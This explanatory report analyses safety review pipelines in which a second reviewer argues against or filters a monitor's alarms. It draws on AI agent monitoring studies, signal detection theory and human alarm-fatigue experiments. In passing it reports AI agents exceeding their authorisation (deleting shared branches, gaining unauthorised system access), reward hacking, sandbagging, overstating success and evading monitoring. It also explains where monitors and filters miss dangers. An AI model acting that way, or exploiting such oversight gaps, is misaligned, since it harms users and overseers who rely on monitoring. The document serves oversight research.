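# Safety review pipelines with a role that argues against raising alarms

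## What a dismissal role is and which errors it trades

A safety review pipeline is a series of checks that looks for a few dangerous cases among many harmless ones. AI companies use these pipelines to watch AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), hospitals to watch patients, and online platforms to watch what people post. The first check is a monitor, a program or person that raises an alarm when a case looks dangerous. Some pipelines add a dismissal role, filled by a human or AI reviewer whose job is to find reasons to dismiss the alarm. People disagree about whether this role makes a pipeline safer, because the arguments that clear harmless cases can also clear dangerous ones.

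A case in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, adapted from the AI company's incident log, shows the difficulty. A user asked an AI agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of changes to a project's files. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its monitor to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

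Suppose the monitor does raise an alarm, and a second reviewer answers that the user asked for the deletion. If the branches were leftovers the user wanted gone, the reviewer is right and has spared the user a pointless interruption. But if a colleague still needed one of them, the reviewer has dismissed a real alarm.

An alarm is a monitor's signal that a case may be dangerous and needs action or review. A false alarm is an alarm on a harmless case, like the leftover branches. A miss is a dangerous case that ends without an alarm, like the colleague's branch once the alarm is gone. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that end without one.

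Precision, the share of alarms that are real, can't be calculated from these two rates alone because it also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all cases that are dangerous. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) measured prevalence in 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of agents overstating their success in around 2% of them and severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2%. Suppose 2% of 10,000 sessions are dangerous, and a monitor has a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 160 of the 200 dangerous sessions and 490 of the 9,800 harmless ones. Its precision is about 25%, so about three in four alarms are wrong, even though the monitor judges 95% of harmless sessions correctly.

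A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, which is the amount of evidence required to raise or keep an alarm, but this causes more misses. Reducing both errors together requires better discrimination, meaning the system's ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones at any threshold. A dismissal role could raise the threshold or improve discrimination. A reviewer who accepts any plausible excuse for the branch deletion only raises the threshold, whereas one who looks up who last worked on each branch adds new information.

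### Four ways to dismiss an alarm

How much harm a mistaken reviewer can do depends on its power. A filter can delete the alarm on its own authority. The branches are then deleted without anyone being told, and if the filter was wrong, the case is a miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has such a filter in its "auto mode", which approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. A quick check, told to "err on the side of blocking", looks at each risky action, and a slower check then reconsiders only the actions that the quick one flagged. The slower check is a dismissal role, even though its instructions are to reason carefully rather than to make excuses, because Anthropic added it to reduce false alarms and it can only clear actions, never flag new ones.

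A defence role can only argue the agent's side, for example that the user asked for the action or that the branches look old. A separate judge decides, so a dangerous case is missed only if the defence's argument is misleading and the judge accepts it.

In other pipelines, the reviewer can move an alarm down a queue, where staff may still read it. But if alarms arrive faster than staff can read them, an alarm placed low enough is effectively deleted, though it won't be recorded as deleted.

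An appeal comes after someone has acted on the alarm. The system has blocked the deletion, or a platform has taken down a post, and the person affected asks for a reversal. Until the appeal succeeds, any danger stays contained, but if the alarm was false, an innocent person has to live with its effects.

A neutral critic may argue for or against the alarm, so the side it takes is evidence. A dismissal role argues against every alarm, deserved or not, so the judge can learn only from how good its argument is. A neutral critic that also reads unflagged cases can find dangers the monitor missed, which no dismissal role can do.

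The defence that the user asked for a command can be true but irrelevant, because the command may also do things the user didn't ask for. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who told an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool, which also overwrote one of the project's source files. In another case, a database update that the user had requested also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed both commands. A report of what each command did when run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, would have justified blocking them, but reasoning about the user's wishes could not have revealed those effects.

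Anthropic found a related weakness when it examined auto mode's misses. In most of them, the classifier had detected the danger but treated something the user had said, such as a request to "clean up" a piece of work, as consent to everything the agent then did. These mistakes matter more than random ones because they recur in the same kind of case, where a helpful agent goes beyond what the user authorised.

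### Why designers want one anyway

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code's default was to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic says that people stop paying close attention to what they are approving when they click "approve" this often. This is called alarm fatigue, the decline in people's response to alarms after many false or unimportant ones. Where dangerous cases are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, as in the example of the 10,000 sessions, and it gives no protection if people ignore its alarms.

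Monitors can raise false alarms for mundane reasons. *Parallax* (2026) tested a security system for AI agents on 50 legitimate actions, and on its strictest setting the system blocked 18 of them. Fourteen of those blocks came from a classifier that mistook ordinary file writes, file deletions, emails and web requests for attempts to hijack the agent, with a confidence of 1.00. The classifier had been trained on the text of hijacking attempts, which does not look much like an agent's commands. On the default setting, these types of action skip the classifier and go to an evaluator that considers the context, and the system blocked none of the 50. The test is good evidence about false alarms, but it cannot measure misses because all 50 actions were harmless.

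Training can also push a monitor towards false alarms. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first rewarded the auditors for how concerning their findings were, or for finding a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to announce conclusions they had not established. Basing the reward on a comparison of two investigations of the same model helped, but Rosu and Wang still had to mix in models with nothing planted in them to keep false alarms low.

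Some reviews also involve more transcripts than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched its records after four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million. One person working full time, at a minute per transcript, would need more than 70 years to read those. Claude reviewed them instead, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding the four again is some reassurance that the review did not dismiss real cases wholesale, but four is a small sample for testing a reviewer.

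### How often monitors err

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in 22 language models serving as monitors. Its 3,010 samples come in matched pairs, with one response to each task that misbehaves and one that does not. The misbehaviour is of three kinds: safety and permission violations, such as insecure code and answers to harmful requests; sycophancy and bias, where a hint or someone's stated opinion sways the answer; and specification gaming, where the model exploits a loophole in how its work is checked. The monitor reads the task and the response and answers yes or no to whether the response misbehaves. In a second version of the test, a monitor that answers yes must also quote its evidence.

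Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and false-alarm rates varied about as widely. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 across the 22 models. But the correlation accounts for under a third of the variation between models, and many monitors were worse than another monitor on both measures. So the models differ in how well they tell real problems from harmless cases, as well as in how readily they raise an alarm.

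On safety and permission violations, the demand for evidence noticeably lowered the miss rate but sharply raised the false-alarm rate. Yang and colleagues suspect that it encourages monitors to over-interpret whatever text they can quote. A dismissal role is told to look for evidence of innocence instead, which would probably produce some over-interpretation too, though the benchmark did not test this. On sycophancy and bias, monitors missed a great deal and raised few false alarms under either version of the test. A dismissal role would help little there, because it would have few false alarms to remove, and every real alarm it removed would add to an already high miss rate.

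Training can reduce both misses and false alarms, but the improvement may not extend to other kinds of danger. Before training, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct missed 59% of insecure code and raised false alarms on 29% of secure code. After training on examples of that type, those rates fell to 0% and 3%. The same training raised its miss rate on specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. A designer who tests a monitor only on the kind of danger it was trained on will not notice if it has become much worse at detecting others.

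Half the samples in *AutoMonitor-Bench* are dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary use, and most are short compared with the logs of working agents. Monitors seem to be less accurate on longer logs. *RH-Detect* (2026) tests how well monitors detect reward hacking, which means cheating on a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Its four strongest monitors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two collections of long agent logs than on the other open-ended material.

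One of those collections is MALT, from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. It contains logs that human reviewers labelled for misbehaviour. In the original test, the best monitors caught around 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the test with two of the original models and three newer ones, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. The sandbagging figure is less trustworthy because researchers typically made those logs by telling a model to sabotage its task and then removing the instruction from its recorded reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

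OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives a catch rate of about 98% for reward hacking and 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. That ratio depends on both the auditor and how common reward hacking is in the logs. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a 98% catch rate, it would arise if about one log in thirty contained reward hacking. If reward hacking were ten times rarer, there would be about fifteen false alarms for each real catch. Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but do not look feasible where it is very important to catch nearly every case.

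They also pass on a warning from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The investigators relied on AI to read about 1,300 transcripts, some millions of tokens long, and noticed that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing without questioning it. The model did this without being asked to defend the agent, so a reviewer that is told to defend it starts out more prone to the same mistake.

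### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis, called the miss hypothesis here, is that a dismissal role causes systematic misses. This is trivially true of any filter in the sense that a reviewer who sees only alarms and can only remove them can't lower the miss rate, and raises it by removing any real alarm. The version worth testing is that the role removes a substantial share of real alarms, and does so mostly in cases that have a plausible innocent explanation.

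The rival view, the whole-system hypothesis, is that the role raises the number of dangers that somebody finally acts on. If *D* is the number of dangerous cases, *m* the miss rate of the automated stage, and *a* the share of real alarms on which people act correctly, then

dangers acted on = *D* × (1 − *m*) × *a*.

The miss hypothesis is about *m*. The whole-system hypothesis is about the product, so both can be true together.

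In the earlier example, the monitor raised 160 real alarms and 490 false ones. If the staff can examine only 200 alarms and pick them at random, they reach about 49 of the real ones. A filter that removes nine in ten false alarms and one in ten real ones leaves 144 real alarms and 49 false, few enough for the staff to examine them all. The automated stage then misses 56 dangers instead of 40, but people act on 144 instead of 49. Even if the filter removed half the real alarms, people would still act on more dangers than they would without it. But if the staff have enough time and attention for all 650 original alarms, the filter makes safety worse, because they act on 144 dangers instead of 160 and the only benefit is saved labour.

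The result therefore depends largely on how badly people handle the unfiltered alarms. The sum also gives every danger equal weight. A higher total may not make up for the 16 real alarms that the filter removed if they include the worst cases, or if they were all dismissed on the same excuse and an attacker could learn to supply it.

To test the miss hypothesis, a researcher can run known dangerous cases through a pipeline with and without the dismissal role and see which alarms disappear. Testing the whole-system hypothesis requires counting the final outcomes when real people answer the alarms. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode seems to lead to fewer harmful actions than asking the user to approve each one. This weakly supports the whole-system hypothesis. The comparison used only sessions that Anthropic's own safety pipeline had flagged,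 so it left out any harm the pipeline missed. It also compared the entire automated system with manual approval, so it doesn't show whether auto mode would do better or worse without the slower check that clears alarms.

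## What theory predicts when a second reviewer can dismiss alarms

How a filter changes a pipeline's errors depends on four shares. Let the monitor catch a share *s* of the dangerous cases and flag a share *f* of the harmless ones. Let the filter then dismiss a share *a* of the real alarms and a share *b* of the false ones. (The earlier formula used *a* for the share of real alarms on which people act. That share is *c* from here on.) The whole pipeline then

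catches *s*(1 − *a*) of the dangerous cases, and

flags *f*(1 − *b*) of the harmless cases.

Because *a* can't be negative, *s*(1 − *a*) can't exceed *s*, so even a perfect filter leaves the automated stage's miss rate unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies when doctors diagnose a disease only if two tests are both positive. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, note that this "believe the negative" rule cannot find more disease than one test alone. To reduce misses, the second reviewer has to look at cases the first one cleared, and an alarm from either has to count. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) uses "confirmation" for requiring both alarms and "screening" for accepting either, and warns against mixing them up. An earlier implementation had done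 so by combining the workload of checking only flagged requests with the catch rate of a system in which either stage could raise the alarm.

### An example with 100,000 actions

Suppose AI agents take 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The monitor catches 95% of the dangerous actions and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The filter dismisses 10% of the real alarms and 90% of the false ones.

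| | Monitor alone | Monitor and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms | 95 | 85.5 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| All alarms | 10,085 | about 1,085 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 7.9% |
| Dangers missed | 5 | 14.5 |

The filter shrinks the queue to about a ninth of its size and makes each remaining alarm eight times as likely to be real, but it also nearly triples the number of misses. A company that published only the precision figures would leave out this increase in misses.

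The gain in precision comes from multiplying likelihood ratios. A reviewer's likelihood ratio is the share of dangerous cases it flags or keeps, divided by the share of harmless cases it flags or keeps. The monitor's is 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 and the filter's is 0.90/0.10 = 9. Multiplying the starting odds of danger, 100 to 99,900, by both ratios gives odds of about 0.086, or a precision of 7.9%.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, use this calculation to argue for a second judge in automated red-teaming, where software attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses. They assume a first scorer that flags 90% of successful attacks and 30% of failed ones, and a judge that confirms 85% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones. If 5% of attacks succeed, the judge raises precision from 14% to 57%. The same assumptions imply that the catch rate falls from 90% to 76.5%.

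Noumi and colleagues also describe a less visible source of misses. When testing software can't score an attempt because of an error or a cut-off response, it often records the attempt as a failed attack. They argue that successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to go unscored. A filter that treats alarms it can't judge as harmless would have the same flaw, and its designers might never count those dismissals as decisions.

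### When people gain more than the filter loses

Now add a human reviewer, who recognises a share *c*₁ of the real alarms in the noisy queue and *c*₂ in the filtered one. Without the filter, people recognise *s* × *c*₁ of all dangers. With it, they recognise *s*(1 − *a*) × *c*₂. The filter therefore raises final detection only if

*c*₂ / *c*₁ > 1 / (1 − *a*).

In the example the right-hand side is 1.11, so reviewers have to become at least 11% better at recognising real alarms. If they recognise 50% of them in the unfiltered queue and 60% in the filtered one, they find 47.5 dangers without the filter and 51.3 with it, even though the filter discards 9.5.

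Because *c*₂ can't exceed 1, the condition also means that the filter can help only if *c*₁ is below 1 − *a*. Reviewers who already recognise 90% of real alarms would gain nothing from this filter, and a filter that dismissed 40% of real alarms could help only reviewers who miss more than 40% of them without it. If an alarm blocks the action automatically and no person has to notice it, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both 1 and the filter can only cause dangers to be missed. Experiments on people are needed to measure how far *c*₂ exceeds *c*₁ in practice.

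Limited time can also make the filter worthwhile, as it did for the staff who could examine only 200 alarms. If reviewers here judge perfectly but can read only 500 alarms, picked at random, they find about 5 real ones in the unfiltered queue and about 39 in the filtered one. The filter helps until they can read about 9,077 alarms, a fraction 1 − *a* of the original queue. Beyond that, they would find more real alarms in the unfiltered queue.

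Picking alarms at random is a weak strategy, however. If the monitor scores each action, staff can read the highest-scoring ones first, which has the same effect as raising the monitor's threshold and needs no second reviewer. A second reviewer is worth having only if it filters alarms better than this ranking does.

### The comparison with a higher threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, provides the means to make this comparison. It assumes that every case produces some amount of evidence of danger, and that the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds its threshold. Dangerous cases produce more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give formulas that separate the overlap from the threshold. If *H* is the catch rate, *F* is the false-alarm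 rate, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*k* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The first measure, *d*′, is the distance between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A monitor with a *d*′ of 0 cannot tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The second, *k*, is the position of the threshold, which is 0 midway between the groups and positive when the monitor requires more evidence than that to raise an alarm. (The usual symbol is *c*, but this report uses *k* to avoid confusion with *c*₁ and *c*₂.) The monitor in the example has *d*′ = 1.64 + 1.28 = 2.93 and *k* = −0.18, so it leans slightly towards raising alarms.

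Plotting *H* against *F* for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under this curve is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous case produces more evidence than a randomly chosen harmless one. For this monitor the area is about 98%, even though its precision is only 0.9%.

Changing a monitor's threshold moves it along its ROC curve, while better discrimination raises the curve. A second reviewer that filters alarms usefully should therefore put the pipeline above the monitor's curve.

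The filter in the example passes this test. With it, the pipeline flags 1% of harmless actions and catches 85.5% of dangerous ones, which gives a *d*′ of 3.38. If the designer took the simpler option of raising the monitor's threshold until it also flagged 1% of harmless actions, the monitor would catch about 73% of dangerous ones, or about 13 fewer in every 100 than with the filter.

A rise in precision isn't enough evidence that a filter is worth using. A worse filter, which dismisses 30% of real alarms and the same 90% of false ones, still raises precision from 0.9% to 6.2%. But the pipeline now catches only 66.5 dangers, and the higher threshold would have caught 73 with the same number of false alarms. At this level of false alarms, a filter is worth using only if it dismisses fewer than about 24% of real alarms.

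New information or better reasoning could lift a filter above the curve. The sandbox report described earlier is new information because it records what a command did. A large model that works through a whole transcript may reason better than a small one that skims it, and a company can afford the large model because only a tenth of the actions reach it.

An instruction to look for innocence does not by itself make a reviewer better at telling real problems from false alarms. Stanislaw and Todorov give a parallel from jury research, where the definition of reasonable doubt affected jurors' willingness to convict but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. The instruction could still help if it prompted the reviewer to check something it would otherwise have ignored, but then the improvement would come from the check.

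Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, built a filter that does collect new information. A scanner probes a website for security holes, and the filter resends each suspicious request and gives the new response to a language model. This removed 47.6% of the false alarms, compared with 33.3% when the model had only the scanner's saved responses. Judging requests one at a time also helped, because the scanner's alerts grouped false alarms with real ones, and dismissing an alert discarded both.

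Even so, their best version lowered the catch rate from 80.5% to 62.1% and the false-alarm rate from 18.6% to 9.7%. By the formula above, *d*′ fell from about 1.75 to 1.60. A scanner with an adjustable threshold and the original *d*′ could have reached the lower false-alarm rate while catching about 67%. This five-point difference is well within the margin of error because there were only 21 false alarms to remove, so the filter may be no worse than a higher threshold, but the study does not show that it is better. Sun and colleagues compare it with filters that judge whole groups of alerts, which is an easier test.

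Every false alarm the filter removed concerned SQL injection, an attack that slips commands into a database query, but the filter also dismissed 13 of the 18 real SQL injections. It kept all the real cases of two other attack types. A real SQL injection and a harmless input can produce the same database error message. This fits the miss hypothesis, which predicts that lost real alarms will be concentrated where dangerous and harmless cases leave similar evidence.

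These comparisons of *d*′ assume that the evidence in both groups follows a normal curve with the same spread. One catch rate and one false-alarm rate aren't enough to test that assumption. A designer whose monitor produces scores can avoid it by plotting the monitor's catch rate against its false-alarm rate across thresholds and checking whether the filtered pipeline lies above that curve.

### When the filter shares the monitor's mistakes

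The analysis so far assumes that the filter's errors are independent of the monitor's, which is optimistic. A harmless action that looks dangerous to one model will often look dangerous to another. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains that medical studies commonly assume independence because it simplifies the mathematics and manufacturers rarely report how their tests depend on one another.

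The correction is a single added term. Let *s*₂ and *f*₂ be the shares of dangerous and harmless cases that the filter would judge dangerous if it reviewed everything. As *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* sets out for tests of a disease in sheep, the combined rates are

catch rate = *s* × *s*₂ + covariance among dangerous cases

false-alarm rate = *f* × *f*₂ + covariance among harmless cases.

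The covariance is positive when the two reviewers agree more often than they would by chance. The table applies this to the 100,000 actions, with the same correlation in both groups. Its last column shows how many real alarms would remain if the designer raised the monitor's threshold to reach the same number of false alarms.

| Correlation | False alarms left | Real alarms left with the filter | Real alarms left with a higher threshold |
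|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999 | 85.5 | 72.6 |
| 0.21 | 2,887 | 86.9 | 84.8 |
| 0.39 | 4,505 | 88.0 | 89.1 |
| 0.50 | 5,495 | 88.8 | 90.8 |

Errors shared by the monitor and the filter slightly reduce misses, because a filter that agrees with the monitor dismisses fewer alarms of every kind. But they also reduce the benefit of having a filter. At a correlation of 0.21, the filter is barely better than a higher alarm threshold, and at 0.39 it is worse.

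Those two correlations come from measurements of language models used as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports 0.39 for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item. Neither panel was a monitor with a filter, so the figures are only a guide to what is plausible. If real pipelines have similar correlations, they are close to the point where the filter stops being worthwhile.

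Repeated stool tests for bowel cancer show the effect in real data. Fanshawe and colleagues analysed results from 1,309 patients. The first test was positive in 9 of the 10 patients with cancer and 129 of the 1,299 without it. If doctors had required a second positive, they would have kept 8 of the 9 real alarms and 63 of the 129 false ones. If the two tests' errors had been independent, only about 11 false alarms would have remained, but whatever caused a false positive on the first test often caused another on the second.

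For the same reason, a designer has to estimate the filter's error rates, *a* and *b*, from actual alarms rather than ordinary cases. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* notes that when two tests depend on each other, the second performs differently among people who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative.

A filter's confidence is a poor guide to whether the other reviewer will make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined pairings of a cheap judge with a more expensive one. The cheap judge made fewer errors when it was confident, but those errors were the ones the other judge was most likely to make too.

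Noumi and colleagues recommend that the second stage use a different company's model, a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule. They describe two prompts to the same model as "one detector with extra latency". Given what Hossain and colleagues found across companies, using different evidence looks safer.

Giving the two reviewers different evidence has its own risk, because their errors can also be negatively correlated. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives the example of a PCR test for the coronavirus, which detects the virus itself, and an antibody test, which may turn positive only weeks later, when the virus has gone. A doctor who required both tests to be positive would miss many infections that one test alone would find. A second reviewer that dismissed alarms when it saw no damage could fail in the same way if the monitor was good at catching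 harmful actions before they caused damage.

### Why arguing is different from deciding

The effect of a defence role depends on how the judge responds to its arguments. A judge who already dismisses some alarms unaided may dismiss fewer real ones after hearing the defence, so the pipeline's *a* can go down as well as up.

Suppose the defence can find a strong excuse for 80% of the false alarms in the example and 20% of the real ones. A strong excuse then lowers the chance that the alarm is real from 0.9% to 0.2%. A weak one raises it to 3.7%, because the defence usually has only a weak excuse when the danger is real. A judge who knows these rates learns something from every argument. If the defence could produce an equally strong excuse for every alarm, the judge would learn nothing and should ignore the defence.

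In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) turned this reasoning into a model of how people respond to advocates. The listener in the model knows the speaker's goal, considers what the speaker would have said if the facts were favourable, and treats the absence of a strong argument as a sign that none exists. They tested the model with a game in which two contestants see five sticks that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other wins if the judge decides that they average less. Each contestant reveals one stick to the judge.

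Of the 723 participants, 67% expected a contestant to show the most favourable stick first. When these participants saw a stick that only slightly favoured the contestant's side, their belief moved away from that side, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The other participants stayed at 50.1. So a weak defence can leave a judge more confident that the alarm is real if the judge expected a stronger one. That added confidence is justified if the reviewer arguing against the alarm searched hard for reasons to dismiss it, but not if the reviewer is bad at finding them.

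Judges can also give a defence too much credit. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and Tversky asked students to predict how many of 20 jurors would side with the plaintiff in six legal disputes. Students who read both sides' arguments predicted 11.3 on average. Those who read only the defendant's predicted 9.5, and those who read only the plaintiff's predicted 12.3. The arguments added no facts to the background that everyone had read. The students who read one side knew that they had half the arguments and that the jurors had heard both sides, but they were still more confident in their predictions than those who read both.

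A judge in a review pipeline is in a similar position if the monitor supplies only a score and the defence supplies a page of reasoning. The page may contain no new facts, so any effect it has on the judge's rulings could be a change of threshold, with no improvement in telling real dangers from false alarms. Brenner and colleagues found that the bias was largest in close cases, where both sides had strong arguments, and that it shrank greatly when students had to rate the strength of the missing side. A designer could use the same remedy by having the judge assess the case for danger before ruling.

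### When dismissing an alarm is right

Whether a filter or a judge makes the decision, some dismissals are worth their risk. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real given all the evidence, *C*ₘ the cost of missing a danger and *C*ꜰ the cost of keeping a false alarm. Dismissing costs *p* × *C*ₘ on average and keeping costs (1 − *p*) × *C*ꜰ, so dismissal is right when

*p* < *C*ꜰ / (*C*ꜰ + *C*ₘ).

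In the example, the filter dismisses 9.5 real alarms and 8,991 false ones, or about 946 false alarms for each real one. The alarms it keeps include about 12 false ones for each real one. Dismissing the first group is right if a miss is less than 946 times as bad as a false alarm, and keeping the second is right if a miss is more than 12 times as bad, so the filter makes both decisions correctly between those limits.

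The two piles give averages, but the rule applies to each alarm. For a command that wastes a minute if it goes wrong, a miss may do no more harm than the interruption. For one that deletes a company's only copy of its data, a miss could easily do a million times as much harm, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of danger is far too high to dismiss the alarm. A single threshold for both commands would be wrong for at least one of them.

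A false alarm also does harm by taking attention from real ones. If the staff's time is full, every alarm they read displaces another. When the possible harms are equal, the second reviewer can then apply the rule without estimating how much harm each mistake would do, by dismissing an alarm if it is less likely to be real than the one that would take its place.

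## Experiments on how false alarms affect human reviewers

A filter that discards some real alarms can still lead people to act on more dangers if they respond enough better to the alarms that remain. This assumes that false alarms make people worse at handling real ones. Psychologists have tested that claim since the 1970s, mostly on students doing simulated work, and whether it holds depends on why people respond badly.

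The term "alarm fatigue" covers at least three causes. The first is learned distrust. People who have seen a monitor raise many false alarms expect the next one to be false too. The second is workload. People have too little time to check each alarm properly, even if they trust the monitor. The third is rarity. People who seldom find a danger look less hard and demand more evidence, even if no monitor has ever misled them. Frequent false alarms can cause all three at once, but a filter would not reduce them equally.

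### Learned distrust

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied distrust of alarms by threatening volunteers, cancelling the threat, and measuring how much they feared a second, similar one. He found that false alarms reliably weakened the fear. In later experiments, he also studied how people protected themselves and how well they performed other tasks. Fear is an indirect measure of how reviewers in a pipeline treat alarms, since a reviewer can examine an alarm carefully without being frightened.

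Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how 138 students responded to alarms that interrupted a demanding task. Of these alarms, 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest answered all or none. Bliss (1993) reported in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, the dissertation behind the article, that the urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed response rates only modestly.

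If students who match in this way can't tell true alarms from false ones, raising precision from 25% to 75% triples their chance of responding to a real alarm. By the break-even condition, a filter that raised precision this much could discard up to two thirds of the real alarms without reducing the number of dangers people act on.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant whose alarm system inspected containers of the product. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and flagged 40% of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied the share of faulty containers to set the system's precision at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%. The students practised with feedback and then learned the exact figures.

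At 10% precision, students ended up responding to about 16% of alarms, and at 70% or more they responded to almost all. These are averages, and individual students used different strategies. Of the 35 students at 50% precision or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

Ignoring the alarms was a sensible choice for most of these students. They had no way to check an alarm, a wrong response lost them as many points as a missed fault, and they could earn more by working on something else. So people may ignore alarms because they have correctly judged how reliable the monitor is, in which case better alarms would help much more than urging people to be more vigilant.

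False alarms seem to affect behaviour partly through trust. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 participants a flight task and a signalling system that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. The system's errors were mostly false alarms for some participants and mostly misses for others. False alarms reduced compliance (acting when the system signals), while misses reduced reliance (not acting when it is silent). Participants' trust ratings helped explain the effect of false alarms but not the effect of misses.

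Specific components of trust had this role only in the high-risk group, so experiments with little at stake may not capture it. Chancey and Handley also measured trust without manipulating it, which makes cause and effect harder to establish. In an earlier thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator* (2013), Chancey warned against assuming that trust is the main cause, because other variables might predict people's responses better.

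### When misses replace false alarms

A filter reduces false alarms but adds misses. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared how these two errors affect people. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to report whenever the gauge's value left a safe range. One group had no alarm for the gauge, and three had alarms of different quality.

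Each student completed 80 trials, and the gauge left its safe range in half of them. The perfect alarm made no errors. The alarm prone to false alarms sounded in all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 normal trials. The alarm prone to misses sounded in only 8 of the failures and in none of the normal trials.

| Alarm | Students' *d*′ | Seconds to report a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 |
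| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Students did worse with the alarm prone to false alarms than with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, but took about four times as long to respond to them as students with the perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also followed the moving target less well than those students, even while their alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues take this as a sign that false alarms had damaged both reliance and compliance. Chancey and Handley did not find damage to both.

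The alarm prone to misses did less harm because the students watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures the alarm missed. The result therefore favours a filter only where people can still see what it removes. If AI agents take 100,000 actions and people read only the alarms, they will not see what the filter removed.

### When people can check an alarm

Reviewers of AI agents can usually check what happened by reading the transcript. The students in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment had no way to check, so the second experiment gave 80 new students one. Each check took about eight seconds, always revealed the truth, and kept the student from doing other work in the meantime.

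The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false (10% precision), the students checked most alarms, and no student ignored more than 90% of them. They made the right decision on 98% of alarms at 10% precision but on only 82% at 70% precision, when they more often accepted alarms without checking. If a filter leaves mostly real alarms, reviewers may learn this and stop looking for the remaining false ones.

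Checking took time, so at precisions of 50% or less, students who could check completed about 19% less of their other work than the students in the first experiment. Increasing the time per check to about 14 seconds made little difference, and only three of 60 students in that experiment ignored more than 80% of alarms. But when Manzey and colleagues gave another 60 students a third task to do at the same time, the cry-wolf effect returned. At 10% precision, these students ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%.

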